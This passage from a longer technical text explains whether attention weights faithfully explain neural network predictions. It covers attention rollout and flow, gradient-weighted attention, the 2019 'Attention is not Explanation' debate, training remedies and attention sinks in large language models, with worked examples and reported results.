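The translation network of 2014 had one set of weights for each word it produced, but a transformer has far more. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, so every position gets a weight for every position. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices, then joined the heads' outputs and multiplied them by another matrix. The part of their model that reads the source sentence had six such layers, so for a sentence of 20 tokens it computed 48 grids of 400 weights, or 19,200 in total. "Attention Is All You Need" mentions interpretability as a possible side benefit, since many heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

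Getting one score per word requires reducing all this to a single row. Many transformer classifiers add a special classification token to the text and compute class scores from its final hidden state. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes the most straightforward method, which is to read off this token's attention weights on the other tokens in the last layer.

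That row of attention weights leaves out the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a position keeps its old vector even if its attention weight on itself is 0. It also leaves out the small feed-forward network that transforms each position's vector separately after attention.

A bigger problem is that by the last layer, the hidden state at a word's position also contains information from other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT by using gradients to compute how sensitive each hidden state was to each input token, as a share of the total. A token's median share of the hidden state at its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth, which is the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share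 at 30 per cent of positions. So if the last layer puts a weight of 0.5 on the position of "slow", that weight applies to a hidden state to which "slow" itself may have contributed little.

A hidden state usually still identifies its original word, though. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original token from its last-layer hidden state, and the map picked the right token from the sentence 93 per cent of the time. But an attention weight on that state is still not a weight on that word alone.

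They also proved that different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have single-entry value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a weighted sum of 2, so the model's later computations are the same, even though the first set puts most weight on the outer two tokens and the second on the middle one. Such alternatives exist whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so this affects texts of 66 tokens or more.

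The network's queries and keys still produce only one of these sets of weights, and the network might never produce the others. But the proof means that some of the variation in the weights has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting that part and studying the remainder, which they call effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on the token that separates sentences. This peak disappears in effective attention, so it did not affect the layers' output.

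### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back through the layers to the words themselves. Their simpler method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It averages a layer's heads into one matrix $W_l$, averages that with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

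$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{Rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Consider two tokens and two layers. Token 1 gives all its attention to itself. Token 2 gives tokens 1 and 2 weights of (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. Averaging with the identity and multiplying gives

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.37 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix}$$

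In the second row, token 2 gets 0.37 from token 1 and 0.63 from itself. The raw weight on token 1 in the last layer is only 0.2. Rollout gives a higher value because token 1 also reaches the output indirectly, through token 2's hidden state after layer 1. The direct path contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the indirect path contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the identity matrix, token 1 would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 and look more important than the other token. Rollout assumes that the residual connection carries exactly half of the information in every layer, but nobody measured this. It also counts all heads equally and ignores the value vectors and feed-forward networks. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions.

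Their other method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow from a position in the last layer to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the direct path to token 1 can carry 0.1 and the indirect path 0.3, so the flow to token 1 is 0.4. The flow to token 2 is 0.7. The two flows need not add up to 1, because the method computes each one separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout, and when the text doubles in length, the computation grows about fourfold for rollout and sixteenfold for flow.

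Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, computed the flows to all inputs together and found that the solution is often not unique. In the example, the largest joint flow out of token 2 is 1, but it can be split between the two inputs as 0.3 and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, or anything in between. They add a term to the calculation that selects one solution.

To test their methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key". For 2,000 sentences, they compared the classification token's attention scores with leave-one-out scores, which they obtained by replacing each token in turn with a placeholder. These are the average rank correlations:

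| Method | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 3 | Up to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights of that layer | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow agree with leave-one-out far better than raw attention does. But the raw weights of the first layer do almost as well as either, probably because the hidden states there still represent single words. The results vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations at the last layer of 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow.

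The advantage nearly vanished on a more realistic task. Abnar and Zuidema took a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) that classified the sentiment of sentences, and compared the scores with input gradients instead. The correlations at the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This test used only 100 sentences, but it gives little reason to trust any of the three as a substitute for gradients.

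Rollout needs a correction for decoders, the kind of transformer behind most current language models, because each token in a decoder can give weight only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, token 2 receives something from token 1 at every layer but can never pass anything back. With ten layers that all have weights of (0.2, 0.8) for token 2, rollout leaves it only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ of its own content and assigns 0.65 to token 1. Early tokens therefore score highly just because they are early. Large language models also have attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information, which makes the raw weights even harder to interpret.

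Image transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, so rollout can produce heat maps for some of them too. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, could apply it to only one of the seven image transformers they tested, because the other six have no attention matrix that links a classification token to all patches. For that one model, rollout's maps were stable but located objects poorly.

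### Making the explanation depend on the class

Rollout and flow use only attention weights, which the network computes before any class score. They therefore give the same explanation for every class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, rollout produces the same map for the "cat" score as for the "dog" score.

Gradients can supply the missing information. Let $y_c$ be the logit for class $c$ and let $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ be the output of one attention head at one position. The gradient of the logit with respect to one weight is

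$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \alpha_j} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o} \cdot v_j$$

The value vector, which rollout leaves out, is back in the calculation, together with the effect of the head's output on the class. In "superb but slow", suppose the "positive" logit is the first number of the weighted sum minus the second, and the "negative" logit is the reverse. Each weight multiplied by its gradient gives:

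| | superb | but | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weight × gradient, "positive" | 1.33 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Weight × gradient, "negative" | −1.33 | 0 | 0.27 |

The products for "positive" add up to 1.06, which equals the logit in this one-layer example. The word "but" has the second-highest weight and no effect on either class, while "slow" is the only evidence for "negative".

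Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, extended this idea to all layers. They multiplied the gradients by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. Three months later Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves:

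$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

Here $A$ holds the weights of one layer, $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix and is updated at each layer, from first to last. The row of $R$ for the classification token contains the final scores. The method has the same structure as rollout, but heads and positions that do not contribute to the class drop out. The later paper also gives rules for models that combine text with images, where one set of tokens attends to another.

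Both papers report a deletion test on photographs from ImageNet. These are the areas under the accuracy curve, where lower is better:

| Method | Explaining the predicted class | Explaining the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | same map |
| Rollout | 20.1 | same map |
| Gradient × relevance (2020) | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Gradient × attention (2021) | 17.3 | 16.7 |

The simpler formula does almost as well, so relevance propagation seems to add little here. As in other deletion tests, masked pixels can disrupt a network wherever they are.

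Setting negative products to zero hides the evidence against a class, as the ReLU in Grad-CAM does. In the example, the "positive" map would show only "superb". *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries the full gradient and its absolute value instead.

According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), some relevance propagation methods hold the attention weights fixed and send relevance only through the value vectors, while AttnLRP also sends it through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. With fixed weights, a word's score reflects the content it passes on but not its effect on how much attention other words receive. Even careful propagation rules do not ensure that a word's score matches the effect of removing that word, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where the two differ.

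Some methods use gradients but depend little on the class in practice. GMAR, which *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) lists among the newer methods, uses gradients only to weight the attention heads before a rollout. Poolpol and colleagues tested it on their breast MRI transformer, both as designed and with the maps averaged over all three classes. With attention masking, the deletion area was 0.445 for the original version and 0.444 for the averaged one. A weight on a whole head cannot raise one patch and lower another within that head's map, which may be why the class made so little difference.

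The same comparison gave a very different result for Gradient Attention Rollout, which uses gradients at each position. The deletion area was 0.336 for the class-specific maps and 0.409 for the averaged ones, about the same as for last-layer attention (0.407) and plain rollout (0.413). The averaged version also used absolute gradients, so the class may not account for the whole difference. Still, most of the gain over plain attention seems to come from making the maps class-specific, and tracing the weights through all the layers did not by itself do better than using only the last layer's weights.

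## Can attention weights explain a text classifier's prediction?

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and puts most of its attention weight on the word "waste". In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested whether such a weight shows that the word was the reason for the prediction, and they disagreed about what the results meant. They mostly used small classifiers with a single attention layer. Such a classifier computes one set of weights per text, so there are no layers to combine with a method like rollout, and reading the weights as importance should be easier than in a transformer.

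### Do attention weights agree with other measures?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction.

Most of Jain and Wallace's classifiers used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word, once forwards and once backwards. The hidden state at each position combines both readings, so it can carry information from the whole text. An attention layer and a final layer then produce the prediction. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging classifier, in which each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position.

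For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by the size of the gradient and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are average values of τ for attention, with a range where the two classes differed:

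| Texts | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST, single sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
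| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, they agreed hardly more often than chance. Agreement was much higher for the averaging classifier on every dataset, which suggests that the recurrent encoder causes much of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace suspected this too, since each recurrent hidden state mixes information from many words.

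The gradients were computed with the attention weights held fixed, so they don't capture how a word can affect the prediction by drawing attention to itself or away from other words. Leave-one-out does not have this limitation, and it gave similar results.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even for texts in which one word had received most of the attention.

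"Attention is not Explanation" also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the classifier's output by at most 0.01. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the classifier's output was 0.01 both times.

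A little algebra makes this less surprising. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that one can apply the final layer to each hidden state $h_i$ separately. Since the attention weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, the logit $z$ is a weighted average of the resulting scores $s_i$:

$$z = w^T \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i (w^T h_i + b) = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

Suppose three words have scores of 2, 2 and −1. The attention weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7, and the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.2 + 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.7. The prediction is the same, but the heat maps highlight different words. The average IMDb review in these experiments has 179 words, and the classifier computes only one logit from them, so many different sets of weights usually give the same prediction. Brunner and colleagues proved a similar result for attention heads in transformers.

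Tutek and Šnajder also measured how similar the scores are in trained BiLSTM classifiers. They converted each word's score to a probability for the class that the classifier had correctly predicted. This probability averaged 0.887 on AG News, so a typical hidden state was enough by itself for a confident prediction. When nearly every hidden state leads to the same prediction, moving attention from one to another hardly changes the result.

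The diabetes notes were an exception. Moving the attention changed the prediction a lot for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in the note are almost certain signs of the disease. For example, if three hidden states have scores of 5, −2 and −2, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give a logit of 3.6, but (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give −1.3. Non-uniqueness is therefore worst when evidence is spread over many hidden states, and it can nearly disappear when one word determines the prediction.

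### Removing the hidden state with the highest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the final layer, not which input words matter. They set one weight to zero, scaled the others up so that they again added to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Their main classifiers first summarise each sentence in a vector and then apply attention to the sentences. The tasks were to identify the topic of a question or the star rating of a review, with five or ten classes. For each document, they removed either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. Across four datasets, the outcomes were:

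| What changed the decision | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Removing only the highest-weighted sentence | 7.6–12.2% |
| Removing only the random sentence | about 1–3% |
| Removing neither | 84.2–89.6% |

The sentence with the highest weight therefore tends to be more important than a randomly chosen one. But in most documents, removing that sentence left the decision unchanged, even though these documents typically had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith note that several sentences may carry the same evidence, just as "superb" and "moving" both did in "superb moving film".

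The formula for the logit suggests a further reason. If we remove a part with weight $a$ and score $s$ and scale up the remaining weights, the logit changes by

$$\frac{z - as}{1 - a} - z = \frac{a(z - s)}{1 - a}$$

The effect of removing a part depends on both its weight and how far its score is from the logit. For example, three sentences with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and scores of 0.5, 3 and −2 give a logit of 0.5. Removing the first sentence leaves the logit at 0.5, although that sentence had most of the attention. Removing the second lowers it to −0.125 and reverses the decision.

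Gradients can find such a sentence. If the weights are treated as separate inputs, the gradient of the logit with respect to each weight is that part's score, so the second sentence ranks first. Serrano and Smith used the gradient of the predicted class's probability instead of its logit. They ranked the parts by attention, by gradient, by the product of the two and at random, then removed parts from the top of each ranking until the decision changed. Removing parts by attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them at random. But for every classifier whose encoder mixed information between positions, the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did so first.

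The encoder made a large difference here too. When attention was applied directly to words, recurrent classifiers often kept their decision until most of the hidden states had been removed. Classifiers whose encoder combined each word with only its two neighbours on either side changed their decision much sooner. In classifiers with no encoder, attention ranked the parts at least about as well as gradients did.

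Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, report a more favourable result. They ranked hidden states by attention weight and estimated how much information the states at each rank carried about the output. With a BiLSTM and additive attention, higher-ranked states consistently tended to carry more. The ranking was unreliable when the weights were close together, and the result applies to hidden states, not to the input words.

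### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to the experiments with alternative weights. One was that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. They overwrote the weights separately for each text, whereas a network computes its weights from the hidden states, using an attention layer trained together with the other layers.

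The other objection is that an explanation need not be unique. If a second set of weights gives the same prediction, the first set may still correctly describe how the network reached it. In the example with scores of 2, 2 and −1, the first word supplied 1.6 of the logit of 1.7. Removing it and scaling up the other weights lowers the logit to 0.5, so the word mattered even though attention on the second word could have replaced it. Alternative weights are therefore weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than a failed removal test.

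Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed tests of their own. They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training classifiers whose weights were the same for every word. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a classifier's positive predictions are right with how many of the positive texts it finds:

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
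| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets as poor test cases because attention hardly helped on them. Dropping them removes the lowest correlations in the dispute, those for 20 Newsgroups, but leaves the modest correlations for film reviews and hospital notes.

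Like ROAR, this test trains a new network, so it shows what the task requires rather than what the original network used. Tutek and Šnajder instead replaced the attention weights of an already trained classifier with uniform ones. For a classifier with additive attention, F1 on 20 Newsgroups fell from 90.9 to 81.1 per cent. A classifier can therefore depend on its attention weights even if another classifier could perform the same task without them.

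Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each classifier from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot between copies, so the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found are less remarkable there. But this variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights to explain why a patient got a negative prediction.

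### Can a trained network produce the alternative weights?

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the gap between the two predictions $\hat{y}$, and the second measures the gap between the two sets of attention weights $\alpha$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the two sets of weights further apart. These weights come from one trained attention layer that has to work for all texts, unlike weights set by hand.

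On IMDb, one such network reached an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original's, with an average divergence of 0.405 between the two networks' attention weights. But the weights could vary less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the hand-set alternative put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained alternative spread its larger weights over several words.

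The last test used the attention weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed its attention weights in advance and trained the rest. If the weights point to informative words, the simple classifier should do well. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
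| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the alternative weights on three of the four datasets, and on IMDb and SST they were worse than uniform weights. Ordinary training therefore tends to put attention on informative words.

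Anaemia was the exception, since the alternative weights did as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that notes on anaemia contain a few telling words that are hard to avoid, so the alternative weights stayed closer to the original. The average divergence was about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That gap seems too small to explain such a different outcome.

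The IMDb result also supports the sceptics. The alternative BiLSTM that supplied the guide weights had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, even though its attention fell on words that were of little use to a classifier that processes each word separately. Its hidden states presumably carried the evidence from elsewhere in the review. Someone who saw only its heat maps would be misled about which words mattered, although the network did use those weights. The test shows that a classifier's attention usually falls on informative words, but not that a particular classifier relied on them.

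### What both sides accept

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter call Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing, so both pairs accept that a BiLSTM's attention weights correlate only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out importance scores. Both also found alternative attention weights that give nearly the same predictions. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction can have several plausible explanations.

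Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about what alternative attention weights prove. Jain and Wallace want to know which words are responsible for a prediction, and they think a heat map misleads if a very different one would fit the prediction equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that this standard applies to faithful explanations, while much of the earlier work aimed only for plausible ones. But they too warn against treating attention weights as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction. For a developer debugging a classifier, the two positions lead to much the same advice, which is not to rely on the heat map alone.

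### Should one use gradients instead?

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most of this debate is unnecessary. Researchers usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the person asking is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out are all designed to identify those words. They follow the computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe only one intermediate step, after the encoder has mixed information from different words.

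Convenience is a weak argument for using attention as an explanation, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by how well it matches gradients, since they could use gradients directly if gradients are good enough to be the standard.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, back this position with mathematics. They analysed a classifier with one layer of transformer-style attention. With a single head, word $t$ has an attention weight $\alpha_t$ and a score $s_t$, which is its value vector multiplied by the final layer's weights $W_\ell$. The output is $f = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, and its gradient with respect to the word's vector $e_t$ is

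$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left( W_v^T W_\ell^T + \frac{s_t - f}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^T q \right)$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce value vectors and keys, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The first part of the bracket is the effect of the word's content on the output, and the second is the effect the word has by changing the attention weights. Both parts depend on trained weights that an attention heat map doesn't show.

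For long texts they also derived an approximation of LIME's scores:

$$\text{LIME}_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_h s_h\right)$$

The subscript $h$ stands for the placeholder that LIME puts in a masked word's position. Suppose a word has an attention weight of 0.5 but a score of 0, and the placeholder also has a score of 0. The final layer then cancels whatever attention passed on, so LIME correctly gives the word no credit, but the heat map shows it as the most important word in the text. The proofs cover only one layer without skip connections, and Lopardo and colleagues say the results may not apply directly to deeper networks.

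Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods but point out their limits. Besides the familiar problems with unusual inputs and unreliable methods, a list of word scores cannot describe how words interact. Bastings and Filippova also accept attention for other purposes, such as studying what a transformer's heads do, or helping people finish a task faster with weights trained to match human judgement.

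### How good a yardstick are gradients?

If gradients are unreliable, poor agreement with them may not count against attention. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth. Neely (2021) argues in *Order in the Court* that rank correlation does not measure the quality of an explanation unless the correct ranking is known. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that established attribution methods also agree poorly with one another, especially on transformers, so it is unclear why attention should have to agree with them.

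Whether attention is judged a good explanation can then depend on which method it is compared with. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applied several explanation methods to a model that summarises texts. On one dataset, attention had a rank correlation of 0.64 with DeepLIFT but only 0.1 with LIME.

The type of correlation matters as well. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, object that Kendall's τ gives too much influence to unimportant words, whose order is mostly noise. Consider a made-up text of five words:

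| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The two measures rank the important words in the same order but reverse the order of the last three. Seven of the ten word pairs are in the same order, so τ is only 0.4. Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, is 0.97. In a long review, nearly all the pairs consist of unimportant words.

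Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation on their own LSTM classifiers and found much better agreement between attention and gradients. The correlation averaged 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found a τ of 0.37 and about 0.1. The networks were not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the choice of measure explains part of the low agreement, though probably not all of it. On Amazon reviews the Pearson correlation was only 0.43, and Jain and Wallace point out that noise from unimportant words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher.

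High agreement between attention weights and gradients can be weak evidence that attention explains a prediction. In the formula from Lopardo and colleagues, the whole gradient is multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_t$. If the attention weights are held fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, only the first part of the bracket remains, and it is the same for every word. Ranking the words by the size of this gradient would then reproduce the attention ranking exactly, even for words with a score of 0. This may help explain the high correlations for the averaging classifier, which is similar. Removal tests such as those of Serrano and Smith avoid this problem because they measure a change in the prediction itself.

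### Training for more faithful attention

Mohankumar and colleagues traced the weakness of attention in recurrent networks to hidden states that are nearly alike. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For an ordinary LSTM on IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. When the hidden states point in much the same direction, any weighted sum of them does too, so shuffling the weights changes little.

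Their remedy adds a penalty for conicity to the training objective. On IMDb this lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. With the penalty, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions substantially across the datasets, and removing the highest-weighted states generally changed the decision after far fewer removals. The Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients rose on almost every dataset, for instance from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews.

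The heat maps also became more plausible. On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6 per cent of its attention to punctuation, which made up 11.0 per cent of the text. The new training reduced this to 3.1 per cent. Human judges preferred the new heat maps for 72.3 per cent of the Yelp reviews.

The improvement comes with lower accuracy on harder tasks, such as questions about CNN news articles, where accuracy fell from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the network must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, agreement with gradients fell slightly.

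Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Their most direct method penalises the distance between the hidden state $h_t$ and the word's input vector $e_t$:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On IMDb with additive attention, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1 per cent. Shuffling the trained weights then lowered it by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary classifier. With the penalty, the prediction depends much more on which words receive attention, and each weight corresponds more closely to a single word. Tutek and Šnajder still do not consider this sufficient, because one bad explanation can have serious consequences when someone acts on it.

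Both remedies produce a new classifier with more readable attention. Like the retraining needed for class activation maps, they do not help explain a classifier already in use.

### Does the answer depend on the task?

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the papers that followed the 2019 dispute. Some of them suggest that researchers had concentrated on the wrong tasks. When a classifier reads a single text, attention may be little more than a gate that lets some hidden states through. Changing the trained attention weights harms performance much more in translation, or when a network compares two texts, and the review reports work in which attention did agree with other importance measures.

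The results from Jain and Wallace only partly support this distinction. On SNLI, the τ between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was 0.43 to 0.44, higher than on most of the single-text tasks. But it was only 0.16 on the CNN questions, which also pair two texts, a question and an article. How much a network depends on attention seems to be separate from how well the weights identify important words.

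The review also describes experiments showing that developers can train a classifier to put little attention weight on certain words while still relying on them. A heat map that shows little attention on gendered pronouns, for example, is therefore poor evidence that the classifier ignores them.

Bibal and colleagues are more hopeful about attention than Bastings and Filippova. The network already learns attention weights to improve its predictions, so it would be useful if they could also serve as explanations. The dispute has also already led to better training methods. They recommend further work on effective attention, the part of the weights that influences a layer's output, and on training attention to match human annotations, though the latter mainly improves plausibility.

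They also note that the results are hard to compare because most contributors picked one or two tasks and their own architecture, and that there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Attention heat maps remain in use, and *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) describes them as still relevant for classifying biomedical texts. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from encoder models that classify texts, which work quite differently from language models that generate text one token at a time.

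## Does high attention in a large language model mean high influence?

The 2019 experiments mostly used small recurrent classifiers, whose attention weights tended to fall on informative words. In large language models, most of the attention weight often falls on an attention sink, a token with almost no content.

### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently gets the highest weight in 98 per cent of heads. This token is often a marker for the start of the text. Full stops and line breaks can also be sinks, and in image transformers the sinks tend to be patches of plain background. The pattern appears only after enough training and is weak in the earliest layers. In Llama-2-7B, the first two layers give most of their weight to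 nearby tokens, and the first token dominates in the layers after that.

The first token is a convenient sink because it is the only one that every position in a decoder can attend to. The most influential explanation of why heads need a sink is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The head can still keep its output small by putting its weight on a token with a tiny value vector.

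Researchers have tested this account by changing the softmax. One variant adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens a score of −4 each, meaning none of them matches. The ordinary softmax assigns each a weight of 0.33. The variant assigns each about 0.017, so the weights add up to only 0.05 and the head passes on almost nothing. Su and colleagues report an experiment in which the variant cut the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent.

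Other researchers have traced sinks to a few very large weights in an early feed-forward network. These weights create extreme activations at certain tokens, which make the tokens' keys match almost any query. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which divides its feed-forward layers into 6,144 subnetworks called experts, removing three experts destroyed the sinks and left the model producing repetitive text. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains why sinks exist and the other how they form. But neither fully explains why the sinks' value vectors become so small during training.

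### Weight times value vector

Each token contributes its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to the position attending to it. If the first token has a weight of 0.90 and a value vector of length 0.02, it contributes a vector of length 0.018. A word with a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 1.5 contributes a vector of length 0.15, about eight times as long.

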